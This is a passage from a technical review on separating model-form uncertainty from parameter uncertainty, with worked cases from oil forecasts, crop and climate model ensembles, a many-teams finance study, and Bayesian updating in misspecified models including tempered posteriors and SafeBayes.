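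Conversely, uncertainty about a parameter can survive unlimited training data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where every training example has x = 0 and the outcome there is a fair coin toss. At x = 1, the outcome equals a hidden number J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Examples at x = 0 carry no information about J, so the forecast at x = 1 stays at even odds however many are collected. A single observation at x = 1 would reveal J. The model class contains the true process, with J as a parameter.

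Young also analyses a noisy version, in which the outcome at x = 1 matches J only 90% of the time. Uncertainty about J then accounts for 0.53 bits of the forecast's uncertainty, and more data at x = 0 do not reduce it. Ten observations at x = 1 bring it below 0.01 bits. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what kind of data one can collect.

Many practitioners would say they meant only "reducible by some data". Young replies that common procedures assume the narrower meaning. For example, some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the same source.

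The limit test is still useful if the analyst specifies both the model class and the source of the data, because it then shows which errors more data from that source would remove.

### Polynomials, input variables and noise

The degree of a polynomial is an easy case for the embedding argument, because a line is a cubic whose two highest coefficients are zero. The choice of labels still has some effect. An analyst who lists the line and the cubic separately can give each a prior probability of one half, while one who fits only the cubic, with a smooth prior on its coefficients, gives zero probability to the curve being exactly a line. If the truth is a line, and the noise variance is 0.16 as in the sine example, the second analyst's estimation error with 50 examples is about 0.013. The first analyst's error falls to about 0.006 once the data favour the line.

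If the degree has no upper limit, no polynomial fits the sine curve best, because one of a higher degree can always fit it more closely. The approximation error of the whole class is zero in the limit, but any polynomial an analyst fits has a positive error.

The choice of input variables is harder to classify. Suppose that y = x₁ + x₂ plus noise of variance 0.16, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. An analyst predicts y from x₁ alone and gets an expected loss of at least 1.16. If nobody recorded x₂, all 1.16 is irreducible noise, because no predictor could do better with the available input. If the data set contains x₂ and the analyst left it out, the predictor and its loss are the same, but only 0.16 is noise and the other 1.00 is approximation error.

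Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a similar example to show that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the inputs, the outcomes, the model class and the distribution of the data. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is easier to predict for someone who knows the coin's physical state. The embedding argument covers only recorded variables, since an analyst cannot estimate a coefficient for a missing column.

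How much the choice of noise distribution matters depends on what the analyst wants to predict. The line that minimizes squared error is the same for Gaussian and double exponential noise. But if the two distributions have the same standard deviation, the chance of an error larger than four standard deviations is about 0.006% for the Gaussian and 0.35% for the double exponential. An analyst can therefore usually ignore uncertainty about the noise distribution when predicting the average outcome, but not when estimating the probability of a rare large error.

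### Gaussian processes

*Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) treats parametric uncertainty as uncertainty about finitely many numbers within a known structure, and distinguishes it from a more severe uncertainty about the shape of the process that generates the data. Gaussian processes are difficult to place on either side of this distinction. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a formula called a kernel that sets how strongly a function's values at two inputs are related, usually less strongly the farther apart the inputs are. The unknown is a whole function, which no finite list of numbers describes, yet Bayes' rule gives a posterior for it as readily as for an intercept and slope.

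A Gaussian process's model-form assumptions are in its kernel. In one common kernel, the correlation between values at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²). If every value has a prior variance of 1, then after one exact observation, the standard deviation of the function's value at distance 1 from it is 0.80 for ℓ = 1 and 0.32 for ℓ = 3. An analyst can estimate ℓ, so uncertainty about its value is parameter uncertainty, but the assumption that one ℓ applies everywhere is part of the model's form. With many observations, a process with this kernel can follow almost any continuous curve, so the approximation error is close to zero, but the kernel still determines the error bars where data are sparse.

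Young uses a pair of kernels that are identical for inputs between −3 and 3 and different outside that range. Data from inside the range can never tell the two apart. In Young's simulations, the uncertainty at x = 4 about which kernel applied even rose slightly, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, as the sample grew from 2 to 32 points. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

### Networks that can approximate any continuous function

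Large neural networks seem to be the strongest case for the embedding argument. If a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, the only remaining uncertainty would seem to be about its weights.

Jiménez and colleagues accept that approximation error vanishes for such networks but argue that estimation bias takes its place. In a Bayesian neural network, the prior on the weights is one source of this bias.

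Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, disagree that approximation error disappears. Most Bayesian methods for neural networks spread probability over the weights of one architecture of a fixed size. If even the best predictor of that size falls short of the truth, the prior gives the truth no probability. Ravanbakhsh et al. relate approximation error to the part of a language model's loss that falls as developers add parameters.

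The two positions are compatible because they describe different classes. The approximation theorems guarantee that, for each continuous function on a bounded range and each tolerance, some large enough network approximates the function within that tolerance, but they do not guarantee that one network size is enough for every function. For example, a network with one input and one layer of nine ramp-shaped units computes a function made of at most ten straight pieces. Ten equal pieces can approximate the sine curve between −π and π with an error of about 0.0001, and twenty pieces reduce this about sixteenfold. The error approaches zero as the network grows, but it is positive at every fixed size. It is negligible for a small problem, but the continued gains from larger models suggest that it is not negligible for predicting text.

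The boundary between approximation error and estimation bias also depends on how the analyst describes the class. In the earlier sine example, a penalty that held the line's slope at 0.233 added 0.017 to the loss, which counted as estimation bias because the class still contained the better line. If the analyst had instead forbidden slopes above 0.233, the fitted line and the loss would be the same in the limit, but the 0.017 would be approximation error. A developer who fixes the strength of a penalty in advance has in effect chosen part of the model form.

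### Where model-form uncertainty belongs within epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman count model-form and parameter uncertainty as epistemic because both come from a lack of knowledge. But they set aside doubt about the model class, so their account of how uncertainty falls with more data covers only parameter uncertainty.

Jiménez and colleagues also classify model-form error as epistemic, but they object to calling a measure "epistemic uncertainty" when it leaves this part out. They recommend reading such a measure as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues similarly divide epistemic uncertainty into a part that ensembles can detect and an "invisible" part. The invisible part can even be counted as aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that typical ensembles do this with approximation error when the model class is too restricted.

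Young challenges the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. Under that definition, the uncertainty about J is not epistemic, even though it is pure ignorance. More training data would not remove model-form error either, so classifying that error as epistemic makes sense only if "reducible" includes reducible by changing the model class or the source of the data.

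### A criterion

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the stated class. An analyst specifies the inputs, the set of predictors, the assumptions about noise and the source of the data, then asks which predictor the method would produce with unlimited data from that source. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about how far the current predictor is from this limiting predictor, and model-form uncertainty is doubt about how far the limiting predictor is from the truth. If several members of the class would remain tied even with unlimited data, as in Young's example, the uncertainty is still about parameters, but only a different source of data can resolve it.

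The distinction matters wherever the model class stays fixed. If an analyst uses held-out data to choose among polynomials of every degree, the class is all polynomials, and doubt about the degree is parameter uncertainty. But if a company builds a straight-line model into a device and only ever updates its slope and intercept, doubt about curvature is model-form uncertainty, and new data will not reduce it.

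## How large each part has been in measured cases

Because the approximation error depends on the unknown truth, researchers who measure model-form uncertainty on real problems usually compare two spreads: how far apart the predictions of different models lie, and how uncertain the outcome would be if one of those models were correct. The law of total variance puts both on one scale. For an outcome y and a set of candidate models M, each with a probability,

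$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid M)]}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M(\mathbb{E}[y \mid M])}_{\text{between models}}.$$

If two equally probable models predict 10 and 14, each with a standard deviation of 1, the within-model variance is 1 and the between-model variance is 4, so the choice of model accounts for 80% of the total variance. The within-model variance can include noise as well as parameter uncertainty, so it is often larger than the variance from parameter uncertainty alone.

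### The price of oil in 1986

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices from 1981 to 2020. They ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios, each a set of assumptions about inputs such as supply, demand and growth. They chose one scenario, the "reference", as a plausible median case, but warned readers not to treat it as a forecast. They concluded that the main uncertainty was how quickly prices would rise, not whether they would.

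Averaging the ten models under the reference scenario gives an oil price of about $39 a barrel for 1986, and the spread between them implies a 90% band of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Other forecasters at the time made similar forecasts. According to one estimate that Draper cites, governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on such forecasts.

Draper then worked out what a fuller account of the uncertainty would have looked like in 1980. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 0.32 and each of the others 0.08 or 0.04, depending on how many unusual conditions had to occur together. He weighted the ten models equally. The forum had not estimated the uncertainty of any single forecast, so he assumed a standard deviation equal to 25% of the forecast. The resulting variance, in squared dollars, divides as follows.

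| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Between scenarios | 354 | about 40% |
| Between econometric models in the same scenario | 363 | about 40% |
| Within one model and scenario | 178 | about 20% |
| Total | 895 | 100% |

The choice of econometric model contributed about twice as much variance as everything within a model. But the within-model variance of 178 is assumed, not measured. Draper set the within-model standard deviation at 25% of the forecast, and 0.25² times the average squared forecast of about 2,840 gives 178. Draper considered values from 5% to 30% reasonable, which would give variances from 7 to 256, or 1% to 26% of the total. Within-model variance stays below between-model variance throughout that range. It also combines noise with parameter uncertainty, so the audit does not measure parameter uncertainty separately.

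Two scenarios in which the oil exporters' organization OPEC suddenly loses production capacity account for more than three quarters of the variance between scenarios and about 70% of the variance between models (calculated from Draper's figures). Draper gave each scenario a probability of 0.04. Their average forecasts were $82 and $121, and the ten models differed widely under both. Both scenarios raise the price, but the actual price fell.

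The new 90% band runs from $20 to $92, extending the old band by $41 at the top but only $7 at the bottom. The actual price of $13 fell below even the new distribution's 1% point of $14. Draper argues that $13 was at least no longer out of the question, and that decision makers who had seen this distribution would have hedged more. That seems right, but the distribution was much better at showing that the forecasts were uncertain than at showing where the price might go.

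Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, wanted to recompute the audit but could not get the data or the details of the models and scenarios. Draper did try other scenario weights and reached similar conclusions.

### Disagreement between models and error

Under the reference scenario, the ten oil forecasts had a standard deviation of about $8, but their average was $26 too high. The standard deviation measures only disagreement among the forecasts, which shared an error, as did the ten straight lines fitted to a curve.

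For m models with predictions $f_1, \dots, f_m$, an average prediction $\bar f$ and a true value y,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(f_j - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(f_j - \bar f)^2.$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individual models. The last term is the spread of their forecasts, and it does not contain y. If every forecast had been $20 higher, the spread would have been the same.

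If each model's error is the sum of a part b that all the models share and an independent part with variance τ², the spread among the models estimates τ², and the average of m models has an expected squared error of b² + τ²/m. For the ten oil forecasts τ² is about 64, so the independent parts would typically move the average by only about $2.50. The rest of the $26 miss was shared. Adding more models of the same kind would have reduced only the independent part. The scenario, an input to all ten models, was one source of the shared error, but changing it would not have removed the whole error, since even the lowest scenario average was $29.

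The error of the average can also be much smaller than the spread. *Estimating model prediction error* (Wallach, Thorburn and colleagues, 2016) analysed 27 wheat growth models that an earlier project had run for four sites with measured harvests. The standard deviations below are calculated from the paper's squared errors using the formula above. All figures are in tonnes per hectare.

| Site and year | Measured yield | Standard deviation of the 27 predictions | Error of their average |
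|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1992 | 5.87 | 1.66 | 0.17 |
| Australia, 1984 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| India, 1985 | 4.18 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| Netherlands, 1983 | 7.45 | 1.40 | 0.10 |

Over the four sites, the average squared error of a single model was 1.93, of which the spread made up 1.70, or 88%. The squared error of the average prediction was only 0.23. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to somebody who has to use one without knowing which is best, but the spread overstates the error for somebody who can average all 27. Four harvests are little evidence, however, and the modellers knew the flowering and maturity dates at each site and could adjust their models to them.

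### Structure and parameters in the wheat models

Wallach and colleagues also divided the variance of predictions for years without measured harvests. They ran 25 of the models, each with three values for the water available in the soil: the standard value, 20% less and 20% more. The squared bias of 0.23 came from the four measured harvests.

| Source of squared error, (t/ha)² | Australia, 2009 | Netherlands, 2009 |
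|---|---|---|
| Model structure | 0.75 | 2.44 |
| Soil water | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Interaction of structure and soil water, plus parameters | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Squared bias | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.38 | 3.14 |

Model structure makes up 54% of the total uncertainty at the Australian site and 78% at the Dutch one. The contribution of inputs is probably underestimated, because the exercise varied only one input.

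The parameters are a more serious problem because each model had only one set of values, so a model with badly estimated parameters looks the same as a model with a different structure. Wallach and colleagues place the parameter part in the third row, which would be correct if every run used freshly drawn parameter values. But each model kept the same values for all three levels of soil water, so an error in them would mostly shift all three of its predictions together and show up in the first row. The figures of 0.75 and 2.44 are better read as structure and parameters combined.

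In a separate set of simulations, the differences between models persisted from year to year. In Argentina, the variance between the models' predictions for a single year averaged 2.90. When Wallach and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over 30 years, the variance between models was 2.12. If the differences had been independent from year to year, averaging would have reduced the variance to about 0.1. At the other three sites, the reduction was between 20% and 31%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from individual models predicting consistently high or low yields, which either a wrong equation or a wrong parameter value could cause.

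### Climate projections

Climate scientists can measure the noise within a model directly by running it many times from slightly different starting conditions, because the chaotic behaviour of the atmosphere and ocean makes each run different. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) used seven models with 16 to 100 such runs each in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*. The average of a model's runs gives its response to a particular path of emissions. The variance between runs of one model measures natural variability, and the variance between the seven averages measures model uncertainty. A third part, scenario uncertainty, is the variance between the average projections for different emissions paths.

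They also analysed two larger collections from successive rounds of an international comparison project, CMIP5 with 28 models and CMIP6 with 21. The table gives the shares of variance in projections of local ten-year average temperature, averaged over the globe. The shares for natural variability are what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Decade | Collection | Model | Scenario | Natural variability |
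|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | CMIP5 | 14% | 31% | 55% |
| 2015–2024 | CMIP6 | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| 2045–2054 | CMIP5 | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| 2045–2054 | CMIP6 | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 2085–2094 | CMIP5 | 24% | 74% | 2% |
| 2085–2094 | CMIP6 | 45% | 54% | 1% |

Natural variability is the largest part of the uncertainty in the first decade and contributes almost nothing by the last. In CMIP6, differences between models are the largest part at mid-century. These shares depend strongly on the quantity and the place. For winter precipitation near Seattle, natural variability still accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty at the end of the century. Better models would not remove that part, because it is noise rather than estimation error.

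The two collections also illustrate the difference between disagreement and error. The share due to models is much larger in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, partly because the CMIP6 emissions paths separate later, after 2014 instead of 2005, and so differ less in any given decade. It is also larger because CMIP6 includes models that warm more strongly in response to greenhouse gases. The set of models changed between the two rounds, not the predictability of the climate. When Lehner and colleagues gave more weight to models that reproduced the observed warming from 1981 to 2014, the spread narrowed and the two collections came closer together. This agrees with other research suggesting that CMIP6 models tend to overestimate the response to greenhouse gases, an error that many of them would share.

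Natural variability can also be mistaken for model uncertainty. Before large sets of runs existed, scientists typically had one run per model. They fitted a smooth curve to it, took the curve as the model's response to emissions, and counted the scatter around the curve as natural variability. But a slow natural fluctuation bends the curve, so the method counts it as part of the model's response. Lehner and colleagues tested the method on runs of a single model, treating each run as if it came from a different model. Model uncertainty should have been zero, but the method attributed to it about 10% of the variance in global temperature around 2020, about 25% of the variance in global precipitation in the 2020s, and up to 50% of the variance in temperature in the British Isles.

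This error arises because one run gives only a rough estimate of a model's response, and the method counts the noise in that estimate as a difference between models. It probably explains much of a discrepancy in the precipitation maps for the decade from 2045, where model uncertainty's share is 59% in both CMIP collections under the single-run method but 34% in the seven models with many runs.

Even the better method does not separate model form from parameters, because each modelling centre both chooses the equations and tunes the uncertain numbers in them. Separating the two would require many runs of each model with different parameter values, which the CMIP collections lack. As with the wheat models, the share due to "models" includes some parameter uncertainty.

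### One dataset and 164 teams

An experiment in finance gives a more direct comparison with estimation noise. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 research teams the same 720 million trade records for a European stock index future, covering 2002 to 2018, and asked each team to test the same six hypotheses about yearly trends in the market. Each team chose its own measure and method, and reported an estimate with a standard error, which expresses the uncertainty due to a finite sample.

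Menkveld and colleagues call the spread between the teams' estimates the "nonstandard error" and measure it by the interquartile range, the width of the interval that contains the middle half of the estimates. The first hypothesis concerned market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk. The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, with an interquartile range of 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error was 2.5 points, which for a normal distribution corresponds to an interquartile range of 1.35 × 2.5 ≈ 3.4 points. The spread between teams was therefore about twice as large as sampling error alone would produce.

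Part of the 6.7-point spread is sampling error. If the teams' sampling errors had been independent and all the distributions normal, the choice of method would account for $\sqrt{6.7^2 - 3.4^2} \approx 5.8$ points. But the teams used the same data, so their sampling errors should have been largely correlated and added less to the spread. The part due to method is therefore between about 5.8 and 6.7 points, or 1.7 to 2 times the sampling error. Menkveld and colleagues report spreads of similar size for the other hypotheses, but smaller ones where the teams had fewer decisions to make, as with the trend in clients' share of trading volume.

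One of those decisions was the time scale for measuring efficiency. Some teams compared price changes over seconds with changes over minutes, and others compared days with months. Teams that used short intervals tended to find that efficiency had fallen, while some that used long ones found that it had risen. Both could be right, because prices can become less like a random walk over seconds and more like one over months. The spread in results therefore reflects both uncertainty about the method and vagueness in the question. An analyst who has already settled on a precise quantity should expect a smaller spread.

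Other differences come from poor methods. A daily measure that alternates between 100 and 125 has no trend, but its daily changes are +25% and −20%, which average +2.5%. Compounded over 250 trading days, that average would give a 480-fold increase, while the average daily change in the measure's logarithm is zero. Menkveld and colleagues found that calculations with this kind of flaw added a lot of noise when teams estimated a yearly trend from daily data. One team put the yearly change in market efficiency at +74,491%. Menkveld and colleagues chose the interquartile range to measure spread partly because such outliers have little effect on it.

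After the first round, each team received comments from two outside reviewers, then saw the five best-rated papers and could revise its estimates freely. The interquartile range fell by 47.2% over all the stages. Feedback probably removed some mistakes, but part of the fall may come from teams copying the same few papers. If those papers shared an error, copying them would reduce the spread without correcting the error.

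The teams mostly underestimated how much their results would differ, even though they had an incentive to predict it accurately. Menkveld and colleagues suggest this may be why the problem received little attention until recently. Their experiment is more than twice the size of earlier ones, the first of which was a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

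### Ranking an assumption against the parameters

The oil, wheat and climate comparisons replace one whole model with another, so they do not show which assumption matters. Portone, White and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, propose a way to rank a single assumption against a model's ordinary parameters. They work on simulations of physical systems.

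The analyst first expands the model at the doubtful assumption, as Box and Tiao did with Gaussian errors, and gives the new parameters a probability distribution. For example, a straight line $c_0 + c_1 x$ becomes

$$c_0 + c_1 x + c_2 x^{\alpha}.$$

The pair $(c_2, \alpha)$ now represents doubt about the assumption that the relationship is linear. The analyst then computes how much of the variance of a prediction f comes from this pair as a group. If $X_u$ denotes the group and $X_{\sim u}$ all the other uncertain numbers, two quantities called Sobol' indices measure this:

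$$S_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_u]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_u = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_{\sim u})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The first index is the share of variance that the group causes on its own, and it has the same form as the between-model share in the law of total variance. The second, the total index, also counts the group's interactions with the other numbers. For example, if f = a + b + ab, where a and b are independent with mean zero and variance 1, then the variance of f is 3, the first index for a is 1/3, and its total index is 2/3.

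In the line example, the true curve is $1 + x + 0.1(x^2 + x^3)$ for x between 0 and 2. Before seeing any data, Portone and colleagues assume wide ranges for the intercept and slope and a modest range for the extra term, which represents model-form uncertainty. At x = 1, the intercept and slope then contribute a variance of about 2.4 and the extra term about 0.05, so parameter uncertainty makes up 98% of the total. Fitting the model to 100 measurements with a noise level of 0.05 determines the intercept and slope well, and the extra term then contributes at least as much uncertainty as those two parameters at every value of x.

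Parameter uncertainty can be larger on real data too. In Draper's analysis of the Challenger launch, it made up 0.0338 of a variance of 0.0473. But Dustin and Clarke repeated that analysis with 24 model structures instead of six and found that the between-model part was about seven times as large as the within-model part. The balance also depends on sample size. Dustin and Clarke simulated yes-or-no outcomes that depended on four of ten candidate inputs. As the sample grew, the share of variance due to the choice of inputs fell steadily. The share due to the choice of link function, the curve that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, rose and overtook the within-model share at about 475 observations. By about 900 observations, the total variance was so small that the shares hardly mattered.

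Portone and colleagues' main application is a contaminant carried by water through uneven ground. An equation for the average concentration needs a term for the mixing that uneven flow causes. The averages alone don't determine this term, so the modeller has to assume a form for it. Portone and colleagues replaced the usual assumption with adjustable formulas that allow behaviour between ordinary diffusion and simple transport downstream. The other uncertain numbers were the water's speed, the diffusion within the pores and the location of the source.

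Portone and colleagues then calibrated the model to 20 simulated measurements from one well, at position 1.4 and times up to 0.2, and predicted the concentration at position 4 at time 1.5. Before calibration, the mixing assumption influenced the prediction more than the three parameters together, and after calibration the parameters' contribution was almost negligible. They conclude that further measurement or modelling effort should go into the mixing assumption.

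The ranking depends on how wide a range the analyst gives the doubtful assumption, much as the oil audit depended on the assumed 25%. Portone and colleagues prove that two representations with similar effects on the prediction will have similar indices. In a test, the indices for two formulas differed by only 0.008 and 0.025 on average, but they had constructed the second formula's distribution to reproduce the first's predictions. The result does not prevent a misleading ranking when the analyst's range is too narrow.

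The method often needs 100,000 or more model runs, which is too many for a slow simulation. Calibration also makes the assumption and the parameters correlated, so the total indices can exceed 1 and are only easy to interpret when comparing two groups. In the contaminant example, calibration also gave a wrong estimate of the source location with too little uncertainty. This reduces the variance that the parameters contribute, which may explain some of the mixing assumption's dominance.

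## Bayesian updating inside a wrong model class

In the sine example, the posterior concentrated on a wrong straight line as the data accumulated. This often happens when no member of the model class is true. Bayes' rule compares the members only with one another, and their probabilities add up to 1 even if all of them fit badly.

### The closest member

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a candidate distribution $p_\theta$ is from the true distribution $p_0$:

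$$D(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\left[\log \frac{p_0(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to a candidate is the average amount by which the log-probability of an observation under the truth exceeds its log-probability under the candidate, where observations are drawn from the truth. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

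Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an observer considers only two possibilities, an 80% coin and a 20% coin. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution is 0.105 nats for the 80% coin and 0.382 for the 20% coin, so each toss adds 0.277 on average to the log odds in favour of the 80% coin. After 100 tosses, the odds are typically about a trillion to one. The observer is almost certain that it is the 80% coin and gives the next toss an 80% chance of heads, which is 20 percentage points too high.

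In much larger classes, too, the posterior concentrates near the members closest to the truth in KL divergence. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows this and derives the rate. In a regression that assumes Gaussian noise of constant variance, the closest member is also the best predictor in the class by expected squared error. If the noise variance is a free parameter, its value in the closest member equals that member's expected squared error. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) points out that the closest member then correctly states its average error, even if its curve is wrong.

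These results hold only under certain conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which it is not enough for the prior to meet the usual requirement of giving some probability to the neighbourhood of the closest member. The posterior can also become overconfident when two members are equally close to the truth. If the coin in the example is fair, the two candidates are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds for the 80% coin by four and each tail divides them by four. In 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of about 10⁶⁰ to one in favour of a coin that is no better than the other. Grünwald and van Ommen mention a conjecture that this effect explains overconfident posteriors in studies of evolutionary trees.

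Even without a tie, the posterior can take longer to settle when the model class is wrong. With the 60% coin, the posterior fails to favour the better candidate after 50 tosses about 10% of the time. If the coin really had an 80% chance of heads, this would happen about two times in a million.

### The width of the posterior

Under further conditions on the model's smoothness, the posterior for a fixed number of parameters approaches a Gaussian as the data accumulate. This is the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved a version for wrong models in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, Brunel (2026) replaced the smoothness conditions with requirements on the shape of the likelihood and the prior.

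Two variances matter here. One is the variance of the posterior, and the other is how much the estimate $\hat\theta$ would vary if the analyst collected new samples of the same size. For $n$ observations they are approximately

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\, I^{-1}}_{\text{posterior}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\, I^{-1} J\, I^{-1}}_{\text{repeated samples}}.$$

$I$ is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, and $J$ is the variance of its slope from one observation to another. The two variances agree when the model is correct, because then $I = J$, but they can differ when it is wrong. Both still shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

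For example, suppose an analyst estimates an average and assumes that observations have a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 2. Then $I = 1$ and $J = 4$. With 100 observations, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the estimate varies by 0.2 from sample to sample. The 95% credible interval contains the true average only 67% of the time. If the real standard deviation were 10, the figure would be 16%, and if it were 0.5, nearly 100%. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) confirms that the error can go in either direction, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that it can be arbitrarily large. For the straight line fitted to the sine curve with 250 points, the 95% credible interval contains the best slope about 78% of the time.

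Statisticians call $I^{-1} J I^{-1}$ the "sandwich" because $J$ lies between two copies of $I^{-1}$. In 2013, Müller proposed replacing the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same centre and the sandwich variance. Müller showed that, with enough data, decisions based on this Gaussian have an average loss no higher than that of decisions based on the ordinary posterior, and often lower. *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, describes this work and extends the result to predictive distributions.

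The sandwich covariance accounts only for parameter uncertainty, like the corrected standard error in the sine example. It doesn't move the centre, so the squared error of the predictions stays the same.

### Easy points in a regression

The sandwich correction also assumes that the posterior has already settled near the closest member. Grünwald and van Ommen built an example in which this takes a very long time.

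They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to Gaussian noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to 0. The true curve is therefore y = 0 everywhere. They then fitted polynomials of every degree up to 50, averaging over the degrees with Bayes' rule. The simplest model, a constant, contains the true curve. The class is wrong only because every model in it assumes the same amount of noise at every x, whereas the points at (0, 0) have no noise.

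With 100 data points, about 50 of them at (0, 0), the average curve under the posterior was correct at x = 0 but far from zero at most other values of x, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the correct curve.

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments used 50 input variables instead of powers of x, only four of which mattered, each with a coefficient of 0.1. As the sample grew towards 100 points, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs, and the average squared error was about three times that of the best predictor in the class. The error implied by the posterior was also too low. When they gave every point the same noise, so that the class was correct, ordinary Bayesian averaging performed very well.

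The easy points cause this through their effect on the predictive variance. The variance at x is the noise variance plus the variance from uncertainty about the curve's height at x. When all the inputs are zero, their coefficients have no effect, so nearly all the variance comes from the noise. A model with many inputs can pass close to the noisy points, which makes the noise look small. Averaging over many such models gives a forecast that is very narrow at zero and wider elsewhere. The real data have this shape, but no single member of the class can, because each assumes constant noise.

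Better log scores at the easy points can outweigh bad predictions elsewhere. In the main experiments, the best single member has a noise variance of 1/40. If the averaged forecast has a variance of only 1/400 at the easy points and 1/40 at the others, its log-probability at each easy point is higher than the best member's by ½ log 10 ≈ 1.15 nats. At an ordinary point, an error of m in the predicted mean lowers the log-probability by about 20m² nats. Because the two kinds of point are equally common, the forecast still has a better log score than the best member as long as m is below 0.24. An error of that size is large, since the noise at the ordinary points has a standard deviation of 0.22.

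In the experiment, the averaged forecast had a better log score than the best single member until about 100 points, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. If the model and prior were right, the probability that the average beats a member drawn from the prior by K nats in total would be at most $e^{-K}$. After about 90 points the lead was over 30 nats, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion. They conclude that an analyst who cares only about the log score should use ordinary Bayes, but that a good log score does not guarantee a low squared error when the forecast is an average of many models.

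They also explain why this cannot happen in a class that contains every mixture of its members. In such a class the averaged forecast is a member, so it cannot beat the best member. For ordinary regression, such a class would have to allow the noise to follow any mixture of Gaussians, which they consider impractical.

### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

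$$p_\eta(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}\, p(\theta).$$

The result is called a tempered posterior. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. For the three types of coin and seven heads in ten tosses, η = 0.4 changes the posterior from 2%, 30% and 68% to 13%, 36% and 51%. In a regression with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, η = 0.4 gives the same average coefficients as making the penalty on large coefficients 2.5 times as strong. The models then follow the noise less closely, and the apparent noise level does not collapse.

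The right value of η depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald and van Ommen estimate it with SafeBayes. For each candidate η, SafeBayes goes through the data in order and predicts each point from the earlier ones. It scores each prediction by computing the log loss of each parameter value and averaging these losses over the tempered posterior. It then picks the η with the smallest total loss. With 100 points it chose about 0.4 and predicted very well. It needed about twice as many points to reach a given squared error as ordinary Bayes did in the correct-model experiment, as expected when half the points carry little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes usually did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

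Choosing η by the log score of the averaged forecast does not work, because the bad predictions already do well on that score. This choice tends to select a value near 1.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe the example as "evilly chosen" and say that an analyst who looked at the data would probably have noticed the problem and chosen a better model. With a finite number of candidate inputs, ordinary Bayes eventually recovers, although recovery took much longer with 100 inputs than with 50. They suspected that it would never recover with infinitely many, but had not proved this. The effect shrinks if the easy points are only close to (0, 0). One common prior avoided the problem until they increased the share of easy points. A weakness of SafeBayes is that the η it selects depends on the order of the data, even when the order is meaningless.

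There was little evidence from real data. The one study they knew of, a 2013 thesis, tried a related method on several real data sets, and ordinary Bayes did somewhat better on most of them. They point out that the related method also performed poorly on their artificial example, so the study did not properly test SafeBayes. Their experiment shows that Bayesian averaging can miss a good predictor in the model class, but not how often this happens in practice.

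### Scoring the averaged forecast

Tempering makes the posterior wider, but in an ordinary parametric model with a fixed η it still shrinks to a point as the data grow. A different group of methods changes what the posterior is for. One can describe the ordinary posterior as the distribution $q$ over parameters that minimizes

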